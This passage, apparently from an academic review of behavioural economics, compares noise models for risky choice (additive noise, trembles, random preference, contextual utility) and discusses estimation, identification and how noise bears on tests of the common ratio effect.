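A defender of additive noise can reply that people discard plainly inferior options before weighing the others. Prospect theory, the best-known rival to expected utility, assumes such a step. Loomes and colleagues accept that this defence could work, so they looked for evidence in pairs of gambles where neither was better in every respect.

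### Fitting the models to the same answers

Early comparisons gave mixed results. Carbone and Hey (1999), in *Which Error Story is Best?*, compared a constant rate of mistakes with additive noise, using the answers of 80 participants in Hey and Orme's experiment. They combined each noise model with nine core theories and fitted every combination to each person's answers from the first day, the second day and both days together. After a penalty for extra parameters, the constant rate of mistakes generally ranked higher.

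The averages hide large differences between people. Carbone and Hey print the full ranking for four participants. For two of them, all nine versions with a constant rate of mistakes ranked above all nine with additive noise. For another, eight of the top nine versions had additive noise.

The comparison was also not quite even. Participants could say they were indifferent, so there were three possible answers. The additive model had to predict which of the three a person would give, while the constant-mistake model only had to predict whether the answer was right or wrong. This probably made the constant-mistake model look better than it should have for people who often said they were indifferent. On the other hand, Carbone and Hey warn that their search routine may have missed the best version of that model for some people.

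Loomes, Peter Moffatt and Sugden (2002) combined the models in *A Microeconometric Test of Alternative Stochastic Theories of Risky Choice*. Two groups of 46 people each answered 90 pairwise questions. The best-fitting model combined random preference with a tremble and used rank-dependent utility as the core theory. Trembles became less frequent as people gained experience, which makes sense if trembles are slips made while getting used to the task. Behavior also moved closer to expected utility.

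Butler and colleagues tested an assumption of the additive model instead of comparing overall fit. They allowed each gamble to have its own amount of noise, which is less restrictive than the usual version. But if the noise belongs to the gamble, a gamble that is noisier than another in one set of comparisons should be noisier in every set.

At the University of East Anglia, 138 students chose between a long shot (a 25% chance of £40) and each of a series of sure sums from £4 to £10. They also chose between the long shot and chances of £60 ranging from 10% to 25%. They answered the same questions about a safer bet, which was a 90% chance of £10 for half of them and a 65% chance of £10 for the rest. Everyone made each choice at least three times. The share of people picking a bet falls as the alternative improves, and a gradual fall indicates more noise than a steep one.

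The long shot seemed noisier than the safer bets when the bets were compared with sure sums, but less noisy when they were compared with chances of £60. Three repetitions are too few to draw a curve for each person, but a simpler measure of the change in slope moved in the same direction for 101 of the 138 students and in the opposite direction for 19. This is hard to explain if each gamble has its own fixed amount of noise.

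The random preference model can explain it. Suppose a person's curve varies between the square root (r = 0.5) and no caution (r = 1). The value they put on each bet then changes as follows.

| Bet | Sure sum of equal value | Chance of £60 of equal value |
|---|---|---|
| 25% chance of £40 | £2.50 to £10 | 17% to 20% |
| 90% chance of £10 | £8.10 to £9 | 15% to 37% |

A change in caution has a large effect on how a long shot compares with cash or with the safer bet. It has little effect on how two long shots compare, or on how the safer bet compares with cash.

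Butler and colleagues picked plausible parameters for each competing model, rather than fitting it to their data, and checked whether it could reproduce the pattern. Random preference and Blavatskyy's model could, but contextual utility reproduced only half of it. When the alternative is a sure sum, outcomes range up to £40 for the long shot and up to £10 for the safer bets, so contextual utility correctly predicts noisier choices for the long shot. When the alternative is a chance of £60, the range is the same for every bet, so the model cannot explain why choices are noisier for the safer bets.

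Loomes and colleagues found similar evidence with 274 people, who priced gambles and chose between them, answering every question six times. One gamble paid €22 with an 80% chance and otherwise nothing. Another paid €20 with an 80% chance and otherwise €8. Both paid €17.60 on average. When the researchers compared each person's prices for the two, the riskier gamble had the higher price 41% of the time. If those prices reflected independent errors about the value of each gamble, people should have picked the riskier one about that often. They picked it in 55 of 1,644 choices, or 3%. A person whose caution varies, but who is always at least a little cautious, could give widely scattered prices and still choose the less risky gamble every time.

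The same data are also a problem for random preference. Loomes and colleagues had assumed that each utility function ranks all the gambles consistently. Yet for most pairs, more than 60% of people gave typical answers that no single ranking could fit, because they ranked the gambles one way by price and another by choice or by matching probability. Loomes and colleagues concluded that no account of error could explain this, and that additive noise was still the worse model. The first conclusion now looks too strong, because Shubatt and Yang have since proposed an account of error that produces reversals between measures. Prices have distortions of their own, so the choices in the East Anglia experiment are better evidence against additive noise than the gap between prices and choices.

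Wilcox, however, found that contextual utility explained people's choices in Hey and Orme's experiment better than either random preference or additive noise with a constant spread, and its advantage was greater in prediction. This held with both expected utility and rank-dependent utility as the core theory. The tests used different gambles and scoring methods, and if Carbone and Hey are right that people differ in how they err, there may be no single best model. The evidence is more consistent against two assumptions, that people make mistakes at the same rate on every question and that the noise has the same size for every pair of gambles.

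### Whether the noise matters more than the theory

Drichoutis and Lusk ran an experiment that can be used to check Wilcox's claim that the noise model may matter far more than the core theory for predicting choices. They asked 100 students at the University of Ioannina in Greece to choose between gambles from a list devised by Holt and Laury. In the first question, one gamble paid €2 with a 10% chance and otherwise €1.60, and the other paid €3.85 with a 10% chance and otherwise €0.10. The chance of each gamble's higher prize rose by ten percentage points with each question until it reached 100%. The students answered ten questions at these stakes and ten at five times the stakes. Sixteen failed a check of whether they understood the gambles, which left 84 students and 1,680 choices.

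Drichoutis and Lusk fitted each model to the choices of all but one person, predicted the remaining person's 20 choices, and repeated this for each person. The table shows the resulting log-likelihoods, where closer to zero means better predictions. The mixture model assumes that some choices follow expected utility and others follow rank-dependent utility.

| Noise model | Expected utility | Rank-dependent utility | Mixture |
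|---|---|---|---|
| Additive, normal | −759.0 | −759.4 | −724.7 |
| Additive, logistic | −747.6 | −747.7 | −730.4 |
| Contextual, normal | −733.9 | −714.0 | −705.6 |
| Contextual, logistic | −729.0 | −715.8 | −710.1 |

An analyst who starts with expected utility and normal additive noise gains about 25 points by making the noise contextual and nothing by switching to rank-dependent utility, as Wilcox's claim would suggest. But the same analyst would gain 34 points by switching to the mixture and keeping the noise additive and normal. Once the noise is contextual, switching to rank-dependent utility adds another 20 points with the normal curve and 13 with the logistic one. So the core theory matters here too, and a researcher who tried only additive noise would have concluded that rank-dependent utility was useless.

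None of the gains is large in practical terms. The starting model gives the choices people made a geometric mean probability of 63.6%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Contextual noise raises this to 64.6%, and the best model in the table raises it to 65.7%.

A model that predicts choices better can still imply implausible preferences. Rank-dependent utility, when fitted with contextual noise, implies that people ignore any chance below about 20%. That seems unlikely to describe how the students choose in general, and a different set of questions might well have shown that it doesn't.

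Drichoutis and Lusk put more weight on how much the estimated preferences change from one model to another. They measure caution with a coefficient that is zero for someone who cares only about the average payout and higher for someone more cautious. Their estimates range from −0.632 to 0.687. A person at the low end would value the toss for $16 at about $10.50, and a person at the high end at about $1.75.

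But both of these extremes come from mixtures, and we can learn little about the noise from the difference between them. With normal additive noise, the mixture assigns 86% of choices to cautious people (a coefficient of 0.67) who follow rank-dependent utility, and 14% to risk-seekers (−0.63) who follow expected utility. With logistic noise, it assigns 85% to cautious people (0.69) who follow expected utility, and 15% to risk-seekers (−0.56) who follow rank-dependent utility. The mix of risk attitudes is almost the same in both versions, but the theories are swapped. When expected utility is the only theory used, the coefficient stays between 0.58 and 0.68 across all four noise models.

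This evidence supports a weaker form of Wilcox's claim. The choice of noise model can matter more than the choice between expected utility and one rival theory, and it can determine which of the two appears better. It didn't always matter more in these data, and it affected the comparison of theories more than the estimate of how cautious people were.

### Choices with a right answer

Researchers who study choices between gambles have to infer both preferences and errors from the same choices. Duffy and Smith (2023), in *Stochastic choice and imperfect judgments of line lengths*, avoided this problem by having people choose between two lines and paying them more for a longer line, so every choice of the shorter line was an error. The lines were between 5.6 and 14.9 centimeters long, and the difference within a pair ranged from about half a millimeter to just under two centimeters. Participants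 could see only one line at a time but could switch back and forth for as long as they liked.

Each person made 120 choices. Errors became gradually less common as the difference grew, as additive noise predicts and a tremble does not. The errors also fitted a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, better than a normal one. Independent Gumbel errors on each option produce the logistic curve of the Bradley-Terry model. Duffy and Smith also tested their method on simulated choices with known errors, and it identified the correct distribution in 92% to 97% of the simulations.

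Duffy and Smith also tested strong stochastic transitivity on 56 sets of three lines, and the choices satisfied it in 54. Simulated experiments typically also had two violations, and these disappeared when they pooled 100 simulations, so the two failures are probably due to chance.

Paying people twice as much made them take longer and look at the lines more often, but it did not make them more accurate. Wrong answers also tended to take longer than right ones, although the difference faded as the session went on. Both findings suggest that people were struggling with hard comparisons and not just being careless.

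One result from earlier line experiments counts against noise of a fixed size. For the same difference in length, people were less likely to pick the longest line when the lines were longer. Psychologists have known since the nineteenth century that a given difference is harder to detect between larger quantities. Contextual utility also lets the noise vary, but with the range of outcomes in a pair rather than their size.

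These results may carry over only partly to gambles. The longer line is better in every respect, so random preference alone would predict no errors, yet people made many. But people almost never choose a gamble that is plainly worse, probably because they can read the prizes and probabilities on the screen and compare them exactly, whereas they have to estimate lengths by eye. Additive noise seems to suit quantities that people can only estimate, which may well include how much a gamble is worth to them but not which of two printed prizes is larger.

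## Fitting the model and checking that the data identify it

Once an analyst has chosen a core theory and a noise model, what remains is to estimate numbers that describe, for example, how cautious the person is and how precisely they choose. Analysts usually do this by maximum likelihood, which means finding the values that make the observed answers most probable. A computer will nearly always return an estimate, but very different values may fit the same answers equally well, so the analyst has to check for that separately.

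### From answers to estimates

The analyst begins by writing down the probability of each answer. Take a choice between a sure £20 and a gamble with an even chance of £50 or £5. Suppose that the person's utility for £x is

u(x) = x^(1−r) ÷ (1−r), or ln x when r = 1.

Economists call this constant relative risk aversion (CRRA). Here a higher r means more caution, and the square-root curve has an r of 0.5. With logistic additive noise, the probability of picking the sure £20 is

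P = 1 ÷ [1 + exp(−λ × gap)],

where the gap is the utility of £20 minus the expected utility of the gamble, and the multiplier λ is larger for people who choose more precisely. At r = 1 the gap is 0.235, so a person with a multiplier of 10 picks the £20 91% of the time.

Now suppose that someone answers this question 20 times and picks the £20 in 13 of them. If the answers are independent, the probability of that sequence is P^13 × (1 − P)^7. Products like this soon become tiny, so analysts add logarithms instead:

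log-likelihood = 13 ln P + 7 ln(1 − P).

With λ fixed at 10, the log-likelihood is −18.27 at r = 1 and −15.94 at r = 0.8. It peaks at −12.95 near r = 0.67, so a computer searching over r alone would return about 0.67. When the questions differ, each answer adds the logarithm of its own probability, and the computer searches over r and λ together, along with the tremble if the model has one. Random preference models usually need a tremble. Without it, they give a plainly worse option zero probability, and because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, a single choice of one would rule out the whole model.

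Some experiments also let people say that they are indifferent. The analyst can handle this with a threshold, t. The person picks the £20 if the gap plus the error is above t, picks the gamble if it is below −t, and otherwise says "indifferent". Then

P(£20) = 1 ÷ [1 + exp(−λ × (gap − t))]

P(gamble) = 1 ÷ [1 + exp(λ × (gap + t))],

and the rest is the probability of "indifferent". For the person with r = 1 and a threshold of 0.04, the three probabilities are 88%, 6% and 6%. The computer estimates t along with everything else. A simpler method is to count each "indifferent" as half a choice for each option. But this treats someone who is reliably indifferent like someone who keeps changing their answer, so it can overstate the noise when such answers are common.

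Finally, the analyst tests the fitted model on choices held out of the fitting, because a flexible model can match the answers it was fitted to by following their noise. The analyst adds up the log-probabilities that the model gives to the held-out choices. Holding out whole people, as Drichoutis and Lusk did, tests predictions about new people, while holding out some of each person's answers tests the estimates for that person. The held-out answers should include new pairs, because another answer about the £20 would mostly test whether the model can reproduce a rate it was already fitted to.

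### Separating utility from noise

Utility has no natural unit, so an analyst can double every utility and halve λ without changing any choice probability. As a result, no amount of data can separate the scale of utility from the amount of noise. Adding a constant to every utility also leaves the probabilities unchanged. The analyst must therefore fix a zero point and a scale by convention. One way is to set the noise to a standard size and measure utility in units of noise, as in the Bradley-Terry model. Another is to give the worst outcome a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1, and then estimate the noise.

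The convention of fixing the noise level doesn't change the predictions for one person. But when an analyst compares people, fixing it at the same level for everyone makes a careless person look like someone with weak preferences. *Dissecting the random component of utility* reviews considerable research suggesting that the variance of the noise is unlikely to be constant across people, or even within one person.

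The CRRA formula fixes the scale for each value of r, which leaves r and λ to estimate. Choices from a single pair of options cannot separate these two either. The person who picked the £20 in 13 of 20 questions could have an r of about 0.67 and a λ of 10, or an r of 1 and a λ of about 2.6. A second pair can distinguish these possibilities. If the sure amount dropped to £10, someone with the first set of values would take the gamble practically every time, while someone with the second would take it only about 77% of the time.

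But a second pair doesn't always help. Olschewski, Sirotkin and Rieskamp (2022), in *Empirical underidentification in estimating random utility models*, describe a cautious person and a risk-seeker whose choices on two pairs of gambles are nearly impossible to tell apart. The first pair offers a 37% chance of 18 and otherwise 41, or a 2% chance of 8 and otherwise 56. The second offers a 76% chance of 27 and otherwise 47, or a 12% chance of 29 and otherwise 45. With suitable amounts of noise, the model predicts that both people pick the second gamble 74% of the time in the first pair and 63% of the time in the second. The second gamble pays much more on average in each pair, so both people prefer it, and their choices mainly show how noisily they choose.

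### When more caution predicts fewer safe choices

In the £20 example, the search for the best r missed r = 2, which fits as well as r = 0.67. Both give a log-likelihood of −12.95. With the multiplier still at 10, the predicted share of choices going to the sure £20 is 91% at r = 1, but it falls to 65% at r = 2 and 52% at r = 3. The gamble is worth about £19.55 to a person with r = 0.67 and £9.09 to a person with r = 2, yet choices between this gamble and the sure £20 cannot distinguish the two values of r.

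At r = 3 the gamble is worth only £7.04 to the person, but the model still predicts that they will take it over £20 nearly half the time. Whatever r is, the model never predicts that they will choose the £20 more than about 91% of the time. Someone who picks the £20 every time would therefore get an estimated r of about 1, however cautious they are.

Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models*, proved that the problem is general. Suppose people below some level of caution prefer the riskier of two gambles and people above it prefer the safer one. With CRRA utility and additive noise of a fixed size, the predicted chance of picking the riskier gamble always starts to rise beyond some level of caution. The same holds for constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), the other common family of curves.

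Their earlier paper, *Discrete Choice Estimation of Risk Aversion* (2014), explains the intuition. A more cautious person has a more sharply curved utility function, which can bring the utilities of different sums closer together. In the example, the utilities of £50 and £5 are 2.30 apart at r = 1, 0.18 apart at r = 2 and 0.02 apart at r = 3. Noise that is small compared with the first difference can be much larger than the last.

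The size of the problem depends on the unit of money, even though the unit doesn't change the person's preference. If the analyst counts in pence and leaves the multiplier at 10, the predicted share for the person with r = 2 drops from 65% to 50%. If the analyst counts in units of £10 instead, it rises to 99.8%, and the share for this pair no longer falls as caution rises. Apesteguia and Ballester's proof rules out this last case by assuming that no payoff is smaller than one unit. Wilcox argued that choosing a convenient unit doesn't solve the problem in general, and Blavatskyy showed in 2011 that models with noise on expected utility must go wrong in some cases even if every question offers a sure sum against a gamble.

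Apesteguia and Ballester also looked for the effect in 7,928 choices by 253 Danish adults, with payoffs of up to 4,500 kroner. In 23 of the 36 pairs where neither gamble was plainly better, the predicted chance of a risky choice began to rise at an r below 0.75. The average estimate of r was 0.66 with additive noise and 0.75 with random preference. Their theory predicts a wider gap for more cautious people, and among the most cautious fifth of participants the estimates were 1.47 and 1.87.

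In *Rehabilitating the Random Utility Model*, Conte and Hey (2018) replied that a lower estimate is not necessarily biased, because nobody knows the true value. They also argued that a choice from one pair can show only whether a person's r is above or below the point of indifference, but estimates come from many pairs. To test this, they simulated answers to the Danish questions and fitted both models to them.

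| Source of the answers | r estimated with additive noise | r estimated with random preference |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation with additive noise, true r 0.661 | 0.661 | 0.696 |
| Simulation with random preference, true average r 0.752 | 0.676 | 0.752 |
| The Danish participants | 0.661 | 0.752 |

Each model recovers the true r when fitted to answers it generated, so a varied set of pairs can identify r. This is good evidence against the claim that additive noise leaves r unidentified. But the Danish estimates look more like the second simulation than the first, which suggests that random preference is closer to how these people chose. This is only a hint, because real people differ, while everyone in the simulations had the same r or the same distribution of r.

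Conte and Hey also argue that the rise in risky choices is a real property of CRRA preferences and that the additive model captures it. This is hard to accept because changing the unit of money can remove the rise without changing anyone's preferences.

### Putting the noise somewhere else

Several alternatives avoid the problem in the £20 example. Contextual utility does so because the range of utilities in the pair also shrinks as caution rises. Another method converts each option into its certainty equivalent and adds the noise in pounds. With random preference, the person picks the £20 whenever the r they draw is above about 0.64. In the next table, each model uses the noise level that gives a person with r = 1 a 91% chance of picking the £20, and that level is the same for everyone.

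| r | Noise on expected utility | Contextual utility | Noise on certainty equivalents | Random preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 65% | 56% | 56% | 56% |
| 1 | 91% | 91% | 91% | 91% |
| 2 | 65% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 3 | 52% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

The alternatives agree here but have different limits. Contextual utility works for the gambles Wilcox designed it for, but Apesteguia and Ballester show that it can fail when there are more than three possible outcomes. Adding noise to certainty equivalents works when one option is a sure sum, because £20 is worth £20 to everybody, but it can fail when both options are gambles. Random preference never fails in this way, but it is harder to fit when more than one feature of the preference varies, because the analyst must find every combination of values at which the person would be indifferent.

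In *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models*, Keffert and Schweizer (2024) argue that Apesteguia and Ballester's test is too strict. Suppose two gambles have the same worst payoff and differ only in how risky their better payoffs are. An extremely cautious person cares about little except the worst payoff, so they are almost indifferent between the two. A moderately cautious person may prefer the safer gamble more strongly, so a model could reasonably predict that they choose it more often than the extremely cautious person does.

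Keffert and Schweizer therefore require a model to predict more safe choices from more cautious people only when their preference for the safe option is also stronger. They measure the strength of a preference as the amount of money that someone would have to add to every payoff of the worse option to make it as good as the better one. In the £20 example, the amount added to both of the gamble's payoffs is £2.60 at r = 1, £7.12 at r = 2 and £9.56 at r = 3. The preference for the £20 strengthens as r rises, so noise on expected utility fails even this milder test.

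A model that adds noise to these amounts passes, and it is still a random utility model, which is what economists call a model that adds noise to the value of each option. With CARA utility, this is the same as adding noise to certainty equivalents, because adding £1 to every payoff raises the certainty equivalent by exactly £1. With CRRA utility the two differ, and a model with noise on certainty equivalents is guaranteed to pass only when one of the options is a sure sum.

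Keffert and Schweizer also reanalyzed the Danish data one person at a time. When they gave everyone the same noise on expected utility, the estimates of r fell in a narrow range. When they estimated the noise separately for each person, most estimates of r agreed with those from random preference and from their own model. Analysts who want to keep noise on expected utility should therefore at least let its size differ between people, which requires enough answers from each person to estimate it.

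### Choosing the pairs

We learn little about a person's caution from a choice in which everyone prefers the same option. The gamble for £50 or £5 becomes much more informative when the experimenter offers it against several sure sums. A person is indifferent between the gamble and a sure £25 if their r is about 0.22, a sure £15 if it is about 1.08, and a sure £10 if it is about 1.78. Someone who usually takes a sure £15 but usually turns down a sure £10 therefore has an r between 1.08 and 1.78 under any of the models in the last table.

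Olschewski and colleagues tested this principle by simulating people with known preferences, fitting the model to each person's 60 choices between pairs of gambles, and comparing the estimates with the truth. When the pairs were generated at random, the estimated exponent of the utility function was off by 46% on average, and about 35% of the estimates classified a risk-averse person as risk-seeking or the reverse. The average error was 21% with a set that other researchers had often used, which excluded pairs where one gamble was plainly better or the average payouts differed greatly. It fell to 12% when the set included only pairs on which people within a plausible range of risk attitudes would disagree.

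A good set also mixes close and distant pairs. Close pairs help locate the person's point of indifference, but they reveal little about λ, because a person who is exactly indifferent splits their answers evenly however noisy they are. Very distant pairs also reveal little about λ, since nearly everyone gives the same answer. With a logistic curve, an answer reveals most about λ when the person picks the better option about 92% of the time. The experimenter doesn't know in advance which pairs those will be, so the set needs a range of distances.

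The right number of pairs to repeat is less clear. In Olschewski and colleagues' simulations, 60 different pairs gave estimates at least as accurate as 15 pairs asked four times each, even when estimating the amount of noise. But they fitted the same model that had generated the choices, and a real experimenter doesn't know the right model. Repeated pairs show how often a person contradicts themselves, and this requires no assumption about utility. So it makes sense to repeat a minority of the pairs and spread the repetitions across the session. Hey (2001), in *Does Repetition Improve Consistency?*, found that noise faded with repetition for some people but not for others, and an experimenter who repeats pairs only at the end would miss this.

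The set should also include a few pairs in which one option is better in every respect. These pairs are almost useless for measuring caution, but they help to separate trembles from the noise that affects close comparisons. A few of them are not enough to measure one person's tremble rate accurately. Someone who slips 3% of the time will answer five such questions without a mistake about 86% of the time, so the experimenter usually has to estimate the rate for the group.

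Even a well-chosen set of choices may need to be large. Olschewski and colleagues needed about 180 choices per person, all from their most informative set, to bring the average error in the exponent down to about 5%. The noise was harder to estimate. Rescaling the utilities reduced the noise estimate's tendency to rise and fall with the estimated exponent, but bringing the average error in the noise down to 10% still took about 300 choices. Rescaling did not make the estimates of risk attitude more accurate, and sometimes made them worse.

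Experimenters can run the same kind of simulation before they recruit anyone. They invent people who span the plausible range of caution and noise, generate their answers to the planned questions, and fit the model from several starting values. If people with very different preferences get similar estimates, or the search stops at different values of r that fit equally well, the questions need changing. Experimenters can also generate answers with a different noise model to see how far off the estimates would be if they chose the wrong one.

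## Testing whether a pattern is a preference or noise

An analyst who uses the wrong noise model can misjudge how cautious a person is, and may also conclude that the person violates expected utility theory when they follow it but make errors. Economists have argued about this mostly when studying the common ratio effect, one of the best-known pieces of evidence against the theory.

In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between a sure 3,000 Israeli pounds (A) and an 80% chance of 4,000 (B), and 80% of them chose A. They also offered a choice between a 25% chance of 3,000 (C) and a 20% chance of 4,000 (D), and 65% chose D. Each winning probability in the second pair is a quarter of that in the first, which divides both expected utilities by four and leaves their order unchanged, so anyone who prefers A to B should also prefer C to D. Choosing A and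 D is called the common ratio effect, and choosing B and C is the reverse effect.

*How common is the common-ratio effect?* (Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann, 2023) reexamined 143 versions of the common-ratio test from 39 articles. It found the effect in 85 versions, the reverse effect in 15 and neither in 43.

### How noise can produce the effect

Consider one person with the square-root curve. The sure 3,000 has a utility of 54.8 and the 80% chance of 4,000 has a utility of 50.6, so the gap is 4.2. In the second pair the gap is a quarter of that, or about 1.0. Suppose that the noise is additive and logistic, and that the first gap comes to 2 after the analyst multiplies it by λ. The second then comes to 0.5, and

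P(A) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−2) = 88%

P(C) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−0.5) = 62%.

If the person's errors in the two questions are independent, their pairs of answers will divide as follows.

| | Picks C | Picks D |
|---|---|---|
| Picks A | 55% | 33% (common ratio effect) |
| Picks B | 7% (reverse effect) | 5% |

This person always prefers C to D, but a third of their answer pairs show the common ratio effect and only 7% show the reverse. An experimenter who tested many such people would see the share choosing the safer option fall from 88% to 62%, and might take this as evidence against expected utility.

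The same noise would produce the reverse effect in someone who preferred B to A by the same margin. They would pick A 12% of the time and C 38% of the time, because a smaller gap always moves the choice probability toward one half. So the direction of the bias depends on whether most people prefer the sure amount, as they did in Kahneman and Tversky's experiment.

Neither trembles nor random preference among expected-utility functions causes this bias, because both leave the choice probability unchanged when all the winning probabilities are scaled down. Contextual utility doesn't remove it, because the best and worst outcomes are 4,000 and nothing in both pairs. A drop from 88% to 62% is therefore evidence against expected utility under some noise models but not others.

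### Comparing valuations instead of choices

*Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks* (McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues, 2024) tried to avoid the problem by asking 900 people online for valuations. In one question, people named the sure sum they valued as much as an 80% chance of $30. In another, they named a sum such that they valued a 20% chance of it as much as a 16% chance of $30. The second question divides both probabilities by five, so under expected utility the two sums should be equal. A person with a common ratio preference would name a higher sum in the second question, because they would need more money to accept the safer option there.

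Noise may scatter the second sum more widely than the first, but if the errors average zero dollars, they don't change the average difference between the sums. But when people choose between two options, more noise moves the share of choices for each option toward one half.

McGranaghan and colleagues found no systematic common ratio preference. The appendix to their 2022 draft gives results for 15 combinations of probabilities. In 12 of them, the second sum was lower on average than the first, the opposite of what a common ratio preference implies. Prospect theory, fitted to the same people's answers to the first kind of question, predicted that the second sum would be $3.15 to $8.63 higher.

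"No systematic preference" describes the results across the whole range of probabilities, but not those nearest to Kahneman and Tversky's original ones. With the 80% chance and probabilities divided by five, the second sum was $1.00 higher on average. The researchers also reversed the question, fixing the safer amount at $24 and asking how large the gamble's prize would have to be. On average, people wanted a prize of $36.54 to accept an 80% chance instead of a sure $24, but only $32.22 to accept a 16% chance instead of a 20% chance of $24. The answers of 174 people showed this pattern, which a common ratio preference would produce, while 79 people showed the opposite.

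The same participants also made pairwise choices, and noise does seem to have produced an effect in some of these choices. One group of 65 chose between a sure $22 and a 90% chance of $30, and again with both probabilities divided by five, to 20% and 18%. In their choices, 37% showed the common ratio effect and 9% showed the reverse, but their valuations leaned slightly toward the reverse on average.

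McGranaghan and colleagues also checked whether differences in preference could explain the choices without noise. If so, under some assumptions about how preferences vary, the balance between the effect and its reverse should be the same whether the sure amount is a dollar above or below a person's valuation. If choices are noisy, the effect should be more common when the sure amount is above the valuation, and the data showed this pattern.

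### Are the valuations biased?

Two years later, Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026) replied in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, arguing that valuations are biased under the same noise model that made researchers distrust choices. The Allais paradox is the wider family of violations that includes the common ratio effect.

An example with the square-root curve shows why. An 80% chance of $25 has an expected utility of 4, so it is worth a certain $16. Suppose that noise adds or subtracts half a unit of utility, with equal probability. The person names 4.5² or 3.5², which is $20.25 or $12.25, for an average of $16.25. If both probabilities are halved, the person instead names the sum that would make a 50% chance of receiving it worth as much as a 40% chance of $25. The same noise has twice the effect on the named sum, because the person would receive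 that sum only half the time. They name 5² or 3², which is $25 or $9, for an average of $17. This person follows expected utility, but their average valuations differ by 75 cents in the direction of a common ratio preference.

Echenique and Tserenjigmid prove the much stronger result that any pair of positive average valuations can come from a person who follows expected utility, with a utility curve from the same family, given the right curvature and noise. This holds as long as the gamble's unscaled chance of winning is above one half. Comparing averages is safe for the few people who care only about the average payout.

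This is a good reason to distrust the averages, but it doesn't easily explain the 2024 result. McGranaghan and colleagues had already worked out in their 2022 appendix that the bias favors finding a common ratio preference in the standard case, where both pairs have equal noise and the person is cautious. Yet they didn't find one. Noise could hide a real preference only if it were smaller in the scaled-down question or took some other unusual form.

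A second way to analyze the valuations is to ignore their size and count how many people give a higher sum in the second question. Under expected utility, this should be half of the people whose two sums differ. Curvature doesn't bias this count, but correlated errors can. Suppose the first valuation is off by −$1, $0 or $1, and the second by −$3, $0 or $3, each equally often. If the errors always come in the pairs (1, −3), (−1, 0) and (0, 3), the second valuation is higher two-thirds of the time, even though both kinds of error are symmetric around zero. This objection is weaker because nobody has shown that people's errors are correlated in such an odd way.

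The prices themselves may be the bigger problem. In the scaled-down question, people name a sum that they would receive with a 20% chance. Shubatt and Yang found that changing what people value gambles against in this way can reverse how they rank two gambles.

### Asking what the majority chooses

Echenique and Tserenjigmid prefer to keep the same choices but test whether the majority picks the safer option in both pairs, rather than whether the same share of people picks A and C. The person with choice probabilities of 88% and 62% passes, because both are above one half. Kahneman and Tversky's participants fail, because 80% picked A but only 35% picked C.

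Under additive noise, shrinking a utility gap moves the choice probability toward one half but never past it. So when the majority test is applied to one person's true choice probabilities, this noise cannot produce a false positive for a common ratio preference. The same holds under contextual utility, and under random preference with expected-utility functions.

They also argue that independent additive noise is a poor way to represent expected utility. Adding a random error to the value of each gamble produces a ranking of all gambles that almost certainly violates expected utility. With random preference, every ranking obeys expected utility, and then even the ordinary comparison of shares is unbiased. But this counts against additive noise only if the randomness is part of the preference. If the errors are misjudgments, there is no reason to expect the resulting rankings to obey a theory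 of what the person wants.

By the majority test, 41% of the 143 earlier designs show the common ratio effect and 7% show the reverse. In the 2024 choice data, 10% show each. These counts don't require the majorities to be statistically significant. Echenique and Tserenjigmid mention that allowing for sampling error raises the 41% to 51%, but they allow for it by adding designs that might show the effect, such as one where 48% picked A and 30% picked C. A stricter test would also remove designs where chance could explain one of the majorities.

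Most of these experiments asked many people once each, which is a more serious problem. Suppose everyone in a group follows expected utility with the same logistic noise, but 60% prefer A to B with a scaled gap of 2 and 40% prefer B to A with a scaled gap of 8.

| | Pick A | Pick C |
|---|---|---|
| The 60% who prefer the safer option | 88% | 62% |
| The 40% who prefer the riskier option | under 1% | 12% |
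| Whole group | 53% | 42% |

The group fails the majority test even though nobody in it has a common ratio preference. In the second pair, noise makes the larger subgroup's choices nearly random because its preference is weaker, but has less effect on the smaller subgroup, whose preference is stronger.

Noise can produce even larger reversals if the only constraint is that each person chooses their preferred option at least half the time. Suppose 60% of people always pick A but toss a coin between C and D, while the other 40% toss a coin between A and B but always pick D. Then 80% pick A and 30% pick C, a bigger reversal than Kahneman and Tversky found. This requires different people to be noisy about different pairs. If everyone is instead at least as noisy about the scaled-down pair, C and D, as about A and B, the share picking C cannot fall below half the share picking A. In Kahneman and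 Tversky's case, that minimum is 40%. They observed 35% among 95 people, which is too close to 40% to rule out this kind of noise.

Echenique and Tserenjigmid answer that a test which allows for every kind of noise hardly ever rejects expected utility, even when the theory is false. They simulated 10,000 experiments with choosers who follow prospect theory and have a common ratio preference. The permissive test detected the violation in 3 of them, and the majority test in 9,727. This is a real advantage, but the simulated choosers all had the same preferences, so the simulation does not resolve the objection about mixed groups. Echenique and Tserenjigmid accept that pooled choices are useful only to the extent that people share some preferences.

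They argue that the count is low in the 2024 data because McGranaghan and colleagues tried a wide range of payoffs, most of which make one option so much better that nobody reverses. They tested 3,645 combinations of payoffs and probabilities for another chooser who follows prospect theory, and found a common ratio effect in only 383, or 10.5%. In all 383, the sure amount was within 20% of the gamble's average payout. But none of the combinations produced a reverse effect, while the 2024 data contain as many reverse effects as standard ones.

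The 2022 appendix suggests that the reversals follow a pattern. It lists 60 choice designs in which the experimenters varied the safer amount. Excluding ties, four show the common ratio effect by the majority test and four show the reverse. The unscaled gamble offers an 80% or 90% chance of $30 in the first four and a 20% or 50% chance in the other four. Several majorities are very narrow, and each design had fewer than 100 participants, so this is only a hint that the equal totals combine two different patterns.

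### Using the time people take

An experimenter who asks each person the same question many times can analyze each person's answers separately. The experimenter can also record how long each answer takes. People tend to answer faster when one option seems much better than the other, so a faster answer suggests a stronger preference at that moment.

Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues, in *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, use this to infer preferences without choosing a utility function or a particular distribution for the noise. Let P(x) be the share of a person's answers that go to x, and let F_x(t) be the fraction of those x answers that the person gives within t seconds of seeing the question. The data reveal a preference for x over y if

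P(x) × F_x(t) ≥ P(y) × F_y(t) at every time t,

with a strict inequality at some time. Suppose that the person chooses x in 7 of 10 repetitions. Sort the ten answers from fastest to slowest and count. The answers meet the condition if, at every point in the count, there are at least as many x answers as y answers.

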